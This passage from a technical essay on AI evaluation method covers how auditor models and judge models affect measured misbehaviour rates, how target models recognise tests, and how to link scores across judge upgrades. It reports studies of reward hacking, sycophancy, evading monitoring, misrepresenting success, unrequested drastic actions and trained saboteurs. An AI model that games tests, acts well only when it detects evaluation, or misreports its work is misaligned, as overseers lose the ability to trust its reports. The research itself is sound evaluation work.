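With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around the 0.86 correlation is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Gupta and colleagues also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be if most conversations were harmless. They had refined the judge's prompt using the failures of the two Claude models that came out best, and they did not report agreement between human labellers. Opus 4.1 matched the human labels best at the two ends of the scale, where agreement matters most for a rate based on a cut-off score.

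The altered models were ordinary Claude models with an added instruction to show a trait such as flattery. Bloom failed only on self-promotion, because the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The test was fairly easy because Bloom and the altered model received the same description of the trait, and the model was not instructed to hide it. The result shows that Bloom can detect a strong, open trait that the researcher has described exactly, but it provides little evidence about rare or concealed ones.

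### Why a different auditor gives a different rate

Results from an adaptive auditor are harder to compare than results from a fixed test, because the auditor's second message depends on the target's first reply and two targets never face the same conversation. A more skilful auditor also finds more problems. If the measured rate of problems rises from one year to the next, the target may have become worse or the auditor may have become better at finding them.

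In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with two auditors on the same two targets. They measured *reward hacking* (here, using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks) and sycophancy (supporting a bad code change when the user insists). Each figure in the table is the average score from a panel of three judge models over 20 conversations.

| Behaviour and target | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
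|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking, Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy, Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Grok 4.5 drew out more of the behaviour than the other auditor did in three rows and less in the last, so an evaluator can't make the two auditors' scores comparable by subtracting a constant, as one might for a uniformly lenient judge model.

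Changing what the auditor reads can matter more than changing the model. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, transcripts of Grok 4.5 taking a related benchmark, the average reward hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving it only the abstract of the paper on that benchmark produced most of that rise, so the auditor had probably learned what to try rather than anything about this target. The transcripts had no such effect in a second scenario that described the behaviour in different terms.

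Giving the auditor extra material can also change which target looks worse. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, DeepSeek was more sycophantic than Grok by 2.35 points. After the auditor received a real codebase, Grok was more sycophantic by 0.90 points. The 0.90 gap is within the margin of error, but the codebase clearly affected the two targets differently. Slater and colleagues used no human judges, and their three judge models agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75).

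Bloom's results also depend on the auditor. Gupta and colleagues had four auditor models act out the same scenarios. When the target was altered to become steadily more cheerful, its score differed from the ordinary target's by about six points with most auditors but by only one point with GPT-5. In another experiment, they ranked four Claude models for bias towards their own work at four levels of auditor reasoning. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, was 0.38, equivalent to an average correlation of only about 0.17 between pairs of rankings. Sonnet 4.5 was still almost always the least biased.

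Audit results also depend on how many turns and attempts the auditor gets. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) let a Petri auditor take 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several attempts. On all three targets, the worst attempt scored as more concerning than an ordinary single audit. Some of that difference comes simply from making more attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of a serious finding, eight attempts have a 57% chance of at least one.

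### Rerunning older models with the current auditor

Findings from these audits now appear in *system cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The obvious way to keep results comparable across models is to retest the old models whenever the auditor changes. In this made-up example, the new auditor finds more problems in both models.

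| | Old auditor | New auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 18% |
| New model | not run | 15% |

The new model looks worse based on the two published figures, 10% and 15%, but slightly better based on the new auditor's column. However, with 300 conversations per model, that three-point difference has a standard error of about three points.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested older and newer models on the same 181 seeds, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors. This produced 362 transcripts per target, each scored by three judge models, for 1,086 sets of scores. The newer models did better than their predecessors on most dimensions. The 2025 scores came from different seeds, auditors and judges, so only comparisons within the new run are sound.

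Rerunning has its own bias if developers choose the seeds by testing them on old models. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether the seeds elicit anything. This is a sensible way to avoid useless seeds, but seeds kept because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them will tend to make later models look improved, even if those models would fail just as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seeds chosen another way. Seeds that haven't been tried on any model would give a fairer comparison.

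Developers can also stop the auditor from adapting to the target. Bloom has a static mode that sends every target the same single message, which makes the conversations comparable. However, the auditor can't respond to the target's reply, and some behaviours, such as giving way under repeated pressure, take several turns to appear. A compromise is to use the same version of an adaptive auditor for every target, but that version may become too weak to draw out anything from newer targets. The auditor also has to stay usable. Slater and colleagues had to drop GPT-5.6 Sol from their analysis of harmful requests because the provider's safeguards blocked many of its calls.

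### Whether the target recognises the test

Using the same auditor doesn't keep results comparable if the new model behaves well because it has detected the test. Anthropic's first report lists several clues that can reveal a test, including messages dated 2024 in conversations with models trained on later data. The auditor's writing also differs from people's, as that of simulated customers does. The auditor's messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as human ones and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

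Researchers measure recognition in two main ways. One is to count how often the target's reasoning or reply mentions that it may be in a test. This misses cases where the target recognizes the test but doesn't mention it. The other is the *realism win rate*, used in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). A judge model is shown an audit transcript next to a transcript of real use and asked which is real. The rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, and it would be about 50% if the judge could not tell them apart.

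Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the first measure as a lower bound on recognition and the second as closer to an upper bound, because a model may spot a test when asked even if it did not think about it during the audit. They use a copy of the target as the judge, so the win rate depends on the target's skill as well as on the audit. In one set of ordinary Petri audits, the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If stronger models also behave better when they recognise a test, their scores will improve even if their behaviour outside tests does not.

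Several methods reduce the giveaways:

- For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together these lowered the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by 47.3% (the median relative drop).
- Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In 50 audits per condition, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.
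- Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft four versions of every action. A copy of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and the copy picked the most realistic version.
- Meridian Labs' *Dish* runs the target inside the real software that coding agents use, such as Claude Code, with its actual tools and instructions.

The table shows realism win rates from Ahlqvist and colleagues for the last two methods, the second on coding tasks only.

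| Target | Ordinary audit | With revised drafts | Ordinary coding audit | With Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still picked out the audit in more than nine of ten pairs, so these methods have narrowed the gap but are far from closing it. The gains from revised drafts may also be somewhat overstated, because the model that criticised the drafts later judged the result. But the targets also mentioned tests less often, according to two other judge models. Ahlqvist and colleagues had checked candidate judges for that measure against human labels on 65 transcripts. At least one judge had flagged each transcript, so the check can't show how often all the judges missed a mention of tests.

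Some of the remaining gap comes from the subject of the audit. Adding real prompts and code to a scenario about an impending shutdown left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real prompts and code raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* likewise found that the story's structure and harmful content made audits recognizable even when individual messages looked natural.

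When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to mistake the harmful ones for tests. A realistic audit of harmful conduct may therefore never reach a 50% win rate, and needs a baseline from real conversations of the same kind. The audits in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) have such a baseline because they continue real sessions, so each audit's win rate can be compared with that of the session it continues.

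### How realism changes the measured rate

The evidence is mixed on whether targets behave worse when a test looks real. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5's reward hacking, though 50 audits per condition could easily miss a ten-point change. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, a real codebase lowered the reward hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 when Grok 4.5 audited itself, and from 3.9 to 1.8 when it audited DeepSeek. The judges also rated both sets of audits as more realistic than those without the codebase. Targets may take fewer shortcuts when the work seems real, or the codebase may have tied the auditor to a less effective scenario.

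A realistic audit can also hide an opportunity to act so well that the target model misses it. In Petri 2.0, several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative after the realism changes. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that some targets had missed the opportunity, which now came later and among routine material. A lower rate of drastic steps in such audits is therefore not evidence of better judgment.

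Revised drafts also change the mix of findings. The average score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's earlier findings came largely from drastic, unrequested actions, which the more gradual audits seldom provoked. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm placed inside routine work. A ranking of models by a single average score thus depends partly on whether the auditor is blunt or subtle. The revisions also made audits follow their instructions less closely, most of all in audits of GPT-5.5, where the adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

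Researchers choose an audit's scenarios to provoke a behaviour, so even a perfectly realistic audit would show only how often the behaviour occurs in those scenarios, not how often it occurs in real use. Measuring the latter requires records of real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. An audit can, however, examine situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

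### Auditor models and human testers

The clearest advantage of an auditor model is speed. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. Gupta and colleagues produced their four Bloom benchmarks in a few days. These times are the developers' own estimates, and the 15 minutes came after they had worked out what to test. Still, no human team could plausibly hold 555 long conversations with each of 14 models for a pilot study.

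People are still better than auditor models at deciding what to look for. Anthropic says current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying ones that people have written. In its first Petri study, the auditor's scenarios led some targets to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Human researchers read the transcripts, identified four possible causes and designed controlled variations to test them. Some models still made reports when the documents stated that the conduct was harmless, which suggests they were responding partly to the narrative pattern.

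Auditor models also can't reliably imitate complex software or large calculations, which a human tester could run on a real computer. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a task is actually finished. Some models fail in the auditor role. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, mistook itself for the target in about 10% of cases.

None of these studies gave human testers and an auditor model the same targets and the same hours, so there is no equivalent of the human-human baseline for findings. The nearest evidence comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), in which a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. That is a good result on five models, but the saboteurs had not been trained to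 conceal their behavior, and the design can't show what the agent would have found alone. Redwood Research, in a critique, was unsure whether current assessment techniques would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

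## Changing the judge model without losing the series of results

Any long series of automated scores will eventually need a new judge model. Providers retire the models they host, as Google did with the first judge of GDPval-AA, sometimes in the middle of a study. Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but Google dropped the older one from its cloud platform before the comparison. Even evaluators who keep a copy of an open-weight judge may want to replace it once new systems write answers it can't assess.

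*Pinning* a judge means requesting one fixed version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. Pinning postpones the change to a known date, but the evaluator still has to find out how the next version will affect the scores.

### Three upgrades within model families

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested a common belief that newer judge models are stricter. Old and new versions of three open-weight models scored the same 348 research proposals, so any difference came from the judges. The proposals were derived from machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the papers' soundness and identified their defects. Forty-eight proposals served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 formed the pool.

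| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the anchors, in standard deviations | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors, old and new | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |
| Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
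| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Only Gemma moved in the expected direction, and its shift on the pool could be zero (the 95% interval runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter). Qwen clearly became more lenient, by about the same amount on both sets. These results refute the idea that a new version is always harsher, but three upgrades are too few to establish which direction is typical.

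The Mistral upgrade did far more damage than its average suggests, because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. Only about 20 of the 300 proposals received any other score, so a program's tie-breaking decided at least 70 of the 90 places in the top 30%. Choosing 90 proposals at random would replace 70% of the old selection on average, not much more than the 59% that changed. The 59% is uncertain, because the re-run comparisons in Zhang and Yang's appendices imply about 34% for Mistral, and 52% instead of 39% for Gemma.

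Reading a few of the new Mistral model's explanations would probably not have revealed the problem. The model wrote a different, specific rationale for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed anchors than in clean ones. It failed at turning this assessment into a number, and the failure depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning lowered the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to 65%. On 48 code samples, the same version used a wide range of scores and separated correct from faulty code almost as well as its predecessor.

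Zhang and Yang also checked whether the newer models scored differently because they knew more about the proposals' subjects. Giving both versions identical facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The facts rarely concerned the defects that reviewers had found, so better evidence might have narrowed the gap more.

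### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

To explain why one average cannot describe these changes, Zhang and Yang model the score that judge version v gives to item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a constant that makes the judge lenient or strict, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change has different consequences.

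Suppose proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B gets 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's total is 6.8 and B's is 5.9. If b rises by half a point, both totals rise by half a point and A stays ahead. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, A's total falls to 5.6 and B's rises to 6.8, so the order reverses. If g becomes so flat that every total between 5 and 8 produces a score of 7, the two proposals tie with either set of weights.

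| Failure | What changed | How it shows | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The constant b | Scores shift but items keep their order | Calibrate the old scores |
| Changed order | The weights w | Pairs of items swap places | Rescore the old items |
| Lost resolution | The function g | Most items get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

Calibration converts old scores to the new scale with a formula that uses only the old score. It cannot correct for a change in how the judge ranks items, because two items with the same old score may get different scores from the new judge. After a loss of resolution, a formula could convert every old score to the score the new judge gives most often, but the result would be useless.

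Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change as mainly a moved origin, Gemma's as a changed order and Mistral's as lost resolution. Their main evidence for Gemma is less conclusive than they suggest. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the highest third. A steeper g could produce this pattern by spreading the scores out without reordering the proposals, though a change in b alone could not.

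Comparing each version with itself gives better evidence. The old and new Gemma models each scored the pool twice. Tau between a model's own two rankings was 0.70 for the old model and 0.82 for the new one, compared with 0.51 between the versions. The gap between the versions' scores on individual proposals was also repeatable, as two measurements of it had a correlation of 0.81. Fitting a straight line to the whole pool reduced the spread of these gaps by only about 3%, so most of the change was specific to individual proposals.

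For Qwen, the correlation between two measurements of the gap was only 0.25, so most of the variation between proposals was noise. No formula could have removed that noise, so failing to remove it is not a reason to avoid calibrating Qwen's average.

A changed order can also be an improvement. Of the six judges, the new Gemma model agreed best with the human reviewers' soundness ratings (a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others). An evaluator might reasonably adopt it, even though the old proposals would need to be rescored.

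### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose that evaluators run both judges on a small anchor set before the new one scores anything that matters. The audit has three steps:

1. Check for lost resolution. If more than half of the items get the same score, or if clean and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, do not use the new judge.
2. Check for a changed order. If the old and new rankings agree less than each judge agrees with itself on a second run, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
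3. Check for a moved origin. If the judges put more than 10% of items on different sides of the pass mark, calibrate.

Zhang and Yang estimate that an audit takes about 200 judge calls, though their two audits of commercial models took 288 each (48 anchors, two judges and three repeats). GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash. In both cases, the thresholds they had set in advance for resolution and origin pointed to calibration.

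Those two audits did not apply the test for a changed order, and that test is too sensitive as written. It has no minimum margin, so any real difference in ranking will trigger it if the measurements are precise enough. The GPT versions agreed with each other at a tau of 0.85 on the anchors, and with themselves at 0.89 and 0.92. Under the written rule, the evaluator should rescore everything, even though Zhang and Yang consider this a case for calibration. The rule would also require rescoring for Qwen. A usable rule must state how much reordering is acceptable for the decision at hand.

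Estimates of a shift from the anchors can also be wrong. The estimate was too high for Gemma (0.30 on the anchors, 0.11 on the pool) and too low for GPT (0.45 and 0.73). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave different pass/fail results on 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the pool, and calibration reduced the pool figure to 19%. One reason may be that Zhang and Yang deliberately included clean and flawed anchors. These are necessary for detecting lost resolution, but a random sample of past outputs is better for estimating the average shift.

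In their resampling tests, about 24 anchors were enough to correctly diagnose judges that still worked, as long as the set included both clean and flawed items. About 32 were enough to recognise the collapsed Mistral judge from its repeated scores. They chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them down as a rule only after seeing most of the data, so the numbers are a starting point for other evaluators. The code samples also show that an audit on one kind of task is weak evidence of how a judge will perform on another.

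### Run-to-run variation and equal accuracy

An evaluator who compares one run of the old judge with one run of the new judge may mistake noise for an effect of the version change. Ayyagari had four pinned judges repeat the same comparisons ten times at temperature 0, and the verdicts still varied between runs. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5.16%. The true rates may be higher, because the platform could have returned some stored answers instead of running the judge again.

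Most of this noise averaged out in the rankings of ten systems. Two runs of Sonnet 4.5 produced rankings with an average tau of 0.90, and two runs of Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.92. Between the two versions, tau was 0.78, so about five of the 45 pairs of systems switched order. The version change had a larger effect than a typical re-run. But the least similar pair of re-runs had a tau of only 0.69, so an evaluator who ran each judge once could see a difference as large as the one between versions from noise alone.

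Absolute scores were more sensitive to the judge's version. The average score for the same MT-Bench answers fell from 8.33 with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge to 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times and publishing the individual runs.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that a new judge's results are comparable with the old one's, either. In a 2026 test of eight judges, Yang and colleagues examined whether each step up within a model family brought verdicts closer to human labels. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion one raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and also improved it on Arena votes. No other step in the Qwen3 or MiniMax family made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

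Replacing one MiniMax release with another may affect a series of results. Two judges that each judge 80 of 100 two-option comparisons correctly can disagree on as many as 40 of them if they make their mistakes on different items. Checking continuity requires comparing the old and new judges' scores on the same outputs, which Yang and colleagues did not report.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

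A hosted judge can change without notice, so a company that monitors its product with one cannot tell whether a fall in scores means the product got worse. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled examples, called anchors, into the stream of new outputs. A fault in the product cannot affect the anchors' scores, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge has changed.

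The test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. For each criterion, an imaginary stake starts at 1, and after every anchor the program multiplies it by

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled so that 0.5 means they are equal, and q is the average of g before monitoring began. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to be below q and the stake grows. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

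If the judge has not changed, each multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five criteria and two directions make ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how often someone checks. Suppose q is 0.50, λ is 1 and a stricter judge lowers every gap to 0.45. The stake then grows by 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors.

The usual alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on recent scores each time a new score arrives. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

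A separate monitor watches the product's scores. If only that monitor raises an alarm, Li's rule blames the product. If the anchors raise one first, or within a set number of outputs after the product alarm, the rule blames the judge. Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, with 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five outputs:

- When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, the anchors detected it in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 outputs, they detected it in only four of 60 runs on each.
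- When a stricter prompt lowered the scores, the rule blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries, if it waited up to 300 outputs for the anchors.

The change to Gemini 3.5 Flash was an easy case for attribution because the product monitor is triggered only by falling scores, which a more lenient judge doesn't cause. The stricter prompt is the better test, but in half of those runs the product had also become worse, and the rule is designed to attribute the alarm only to the judge. After such an alarm, the evaluator still has to check the product with a judge whose scores can be trusted.

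Detection was also slow. On chatbot answers, the alarm for the new Gemini model typically came about 500 outputs after the change. All the scores since the change are then suspect, and the evaluator has to replace them or link them to the older ones.

### Four ways to link old and new scores

An evaluator who knows that the judge has changed can connect the results from before and after the change in several ways, or leave them as separate series.

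| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Double scoring for a period | Both judges, while the old one is still available | The difference between the judges is the same outside that period |
| Calibration map | Scores from both judges on an anchor set | The order of items is intact, and the anchors resemble the archive |
| Rescoring the archive | The stored outputs and everything the judge needs to read | The new judge can assess older outputs fairly |
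| Declared break | Nothing | No one will compare scores across the break |

In a period of double scoring, the old and new judges both score every new output, perhaps for two or three releases. This provides far more data than a small anchor set, and the data comes from the outputs being evaluated. It also shows whether the judges differ by the same amount on every system, which is necessary if the evaluator wants to correct scores by subtracting a constant.

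Single scores are noisy, so measuring the shift between judges takes many items. The gap between the two Qwen versions' scores had a standard deviation of 1.14 points across proposals. With one score per judge for each item, 48 items would give an estimate of the average shift to within about 0.32 points either way, and getting to within 0.1 would take about 500. Averaging repeated scores for each item would reduce the number of items needed.

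A *calibration map* uses the anchor scores to estimate the score the new judge would have given an older output. The simplest map adds a constant. A linear map also stretches or compresses the scale, and an *isotonic* map can take any shape as long as it never reverses the order of two scores. A more flexible map needs more anchors, spread over the whole range of scores.

Gemma shows what happens without that range. The old version had given all the anchors between 6 and 8, and the fitted line was

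new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

This map turns a 6 into 3.3 and an 8 into 8.3. It also turns a 4 into −1.7, which is nonsense, because the anchors gave no information about scores that low. Even for Qwen, a map fitted to 24 constructed anchors overcorrected so much that it left a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction. Maps fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three-quarters of Qwen's average shift, but for Gemma, even maps fitted to 80 typically removed only a quarter.

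Rescoring avoids these estimates by having the new judge score the old outputs directly. The entire series is then on one scale, and the old judge is no longer needed. Rescoring changes the published figures for past systems, so readers need to see both the old and new figures. Evaluators with a limited budget can rescore only part of the archive. In Zhang and Yang's simulation with Qwen, 80 to 150 new scores combined with calibrated old ones recovered 90–94% of the top selection that full rescoring would have produced.

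A new judge model can rescore the old outputs because they already exist. When a user simulator or auditor model changes, the evaluator can't reuse the old conversations and has to run the old systems again.

A declared break is the right choice when the old outputs are lost, the old judge is gone and no anchors exist. Evaluators then publish the two parts of the series under different version numbers, and comparisons within each part remain valid. They should also declare a break when they change the questions or the rubric, because the scores then measure something different and no map can make them equivalent.

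### A worked example with six anchors

The invented scores below come from an old judge and two candidates to replace it. Items 1, 3 and 5 are long answers and the others are short.

| Anchor | Old judge | New judge P | New judge Q | Q minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (long) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 (short) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 (long) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 (short) | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 (long) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
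| 6 (short) | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

P and Q both raise the average by exactly one point, and their scores have the same spread, so the two changes would look identical in a report that gave only averages and standard deviations.

Subtracting 1 from P's scores reproduces the old scores exactly. P keeps all 15 pairs of anchors in their old order, so its tau with the old judge is 1. Subtracting 1 from Q's scores restores the average, but the individual scores are still wrong by one or two points. Q reverses five of the 15 pairs, which gives a tau of (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33.

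Suppose system X writes answers like the long anchors and system Y writes ones like the short anchors. The old judge gives X an average of 5 and Y an average of 6. After the correction, P gives the same averages, but Q gives X 6.7 and Y 4.3. A developer who replaced the old judge with Q would therefore report that X had overtaken Y.

Since Q seems to give longer answers higher scores, the evaluator could try a correction that includes length, as length-controlled AlpacaEval does. Such a correction works only for causes that someone has identified and measured. Otherwise the evaluator has to rescore the archive with Q, after checking against human labels whether longer answers deserve the higher scores.

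In practice, six anchors are too few. The evaluator should also rerun the old judge on the anchors, because if five pairs reversed between its two runs, the result for Q would be unremarkable.

### The first switch, from people to a judge model

The same three failures can occur when a judge model first replaces human raters. The judge panel in M-GATE scored answers 0.21 points lower than people did on average, which looks like a moved origin. The search run ranked fifth with UMBRELA's grades and 28th with human grades, which is a changed order. The language models that bunched university essays around the middle of the scale lost some resolution, though far less than the Mistral judge did.

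The linking methods need some changes when a judge model replaces a human panel. Double scoring means paying the panel for one more round while the judge scores the same outputs. The judge can easily rescore the archive of outputs that people scored, but having people rescore later outputs would defeat the purpose of automating. An evaluator who wants to stay on the human scale can keep collecting a small random sample of human labels and use prediction-powered correction.

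Human standards may also have drifted before the switch. An evaluator who compares the judge with human ratings from three years ago links it to the standard of that time. If today's panel labels the anchors instead, the judge is linked to today's standard, and the evaluator has to use trend scoring to connect that standard to the older ratings.

Noise in human ratings can bias a calibration map. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly on the same scale as people, and 65% of the variance in single human scores reflects real differences. A regression that predicts the judge's score from a single human score will have a slope of 0.65. This is sensible for one answer, whose high score may be partly luck. But luck averages out over hundreds of answers, so the map would be wrong to place a system whose human average was two points above the mean only 1.3 points above it. Averaging several human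 ratings per anchor reduces this error, as does correcting the map for the unreliability of single ratings.

Human-labelled anchors remain useful after the first switch. If an evaluator links each new judge only to the one before it, the errors accumulate. With an independent standard error of 0.1 points per link, the fourth judge in the chain has a standard error of 0.2 points relative to the human scale. Linking every judge directly to the same human labels prevents this accumulation, at least while those labels still represent the standard people would apply.

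### Pinning and archiving

None of these links is possible without the right records, and an evaluator cannot recreate most of them after a judge has gone. The archive should contain:

- **Outputs and inputs.** Keep every system's full outputs, together with the questions, reference files and rubrics that the judge read.
- **The judge.** For an open-weight model, keep the weights and a checksum that identifies them. For a hosted one, record the dated version name, the version that the server reported and the dates of use.
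- **Prompt and settings.** Keep the exact wording of the prompt, the temperature, the random seeds and the reasoning budget. The new Mistral judge behaved very differently when only the wording of the rubric changed.
- **Raw replies and repeated scores.** Averages alone cannot show whether a later difference is larger than the old judge's own noise.
- **Rules for ties and unreadable replies.** In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's replies contained no readable verdict. Yang and colleagues ran a debate between judges in which the program counted unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A without recording how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the result came from the debate.
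- **The anchor set.** Keep each rater's label, the instructions and the dates. No one should use these items to adjust a judge's prompt.
- **The link itself.** Keep the data and formula behind any conversion, along with its margin of error.

Even a dated version of a hosted model can change if the provider alters the weights or the software around them. Zhang and Yang could not verify that these had stayed the same, so they treat their GPT results as descriptive. An evaluator who depends on such a judge should score the anchors with it several times while it is available and choose a successor before the provider announces a retirement date. Once the old judge is gone, its scores on any item outside the archive can only be estimated.
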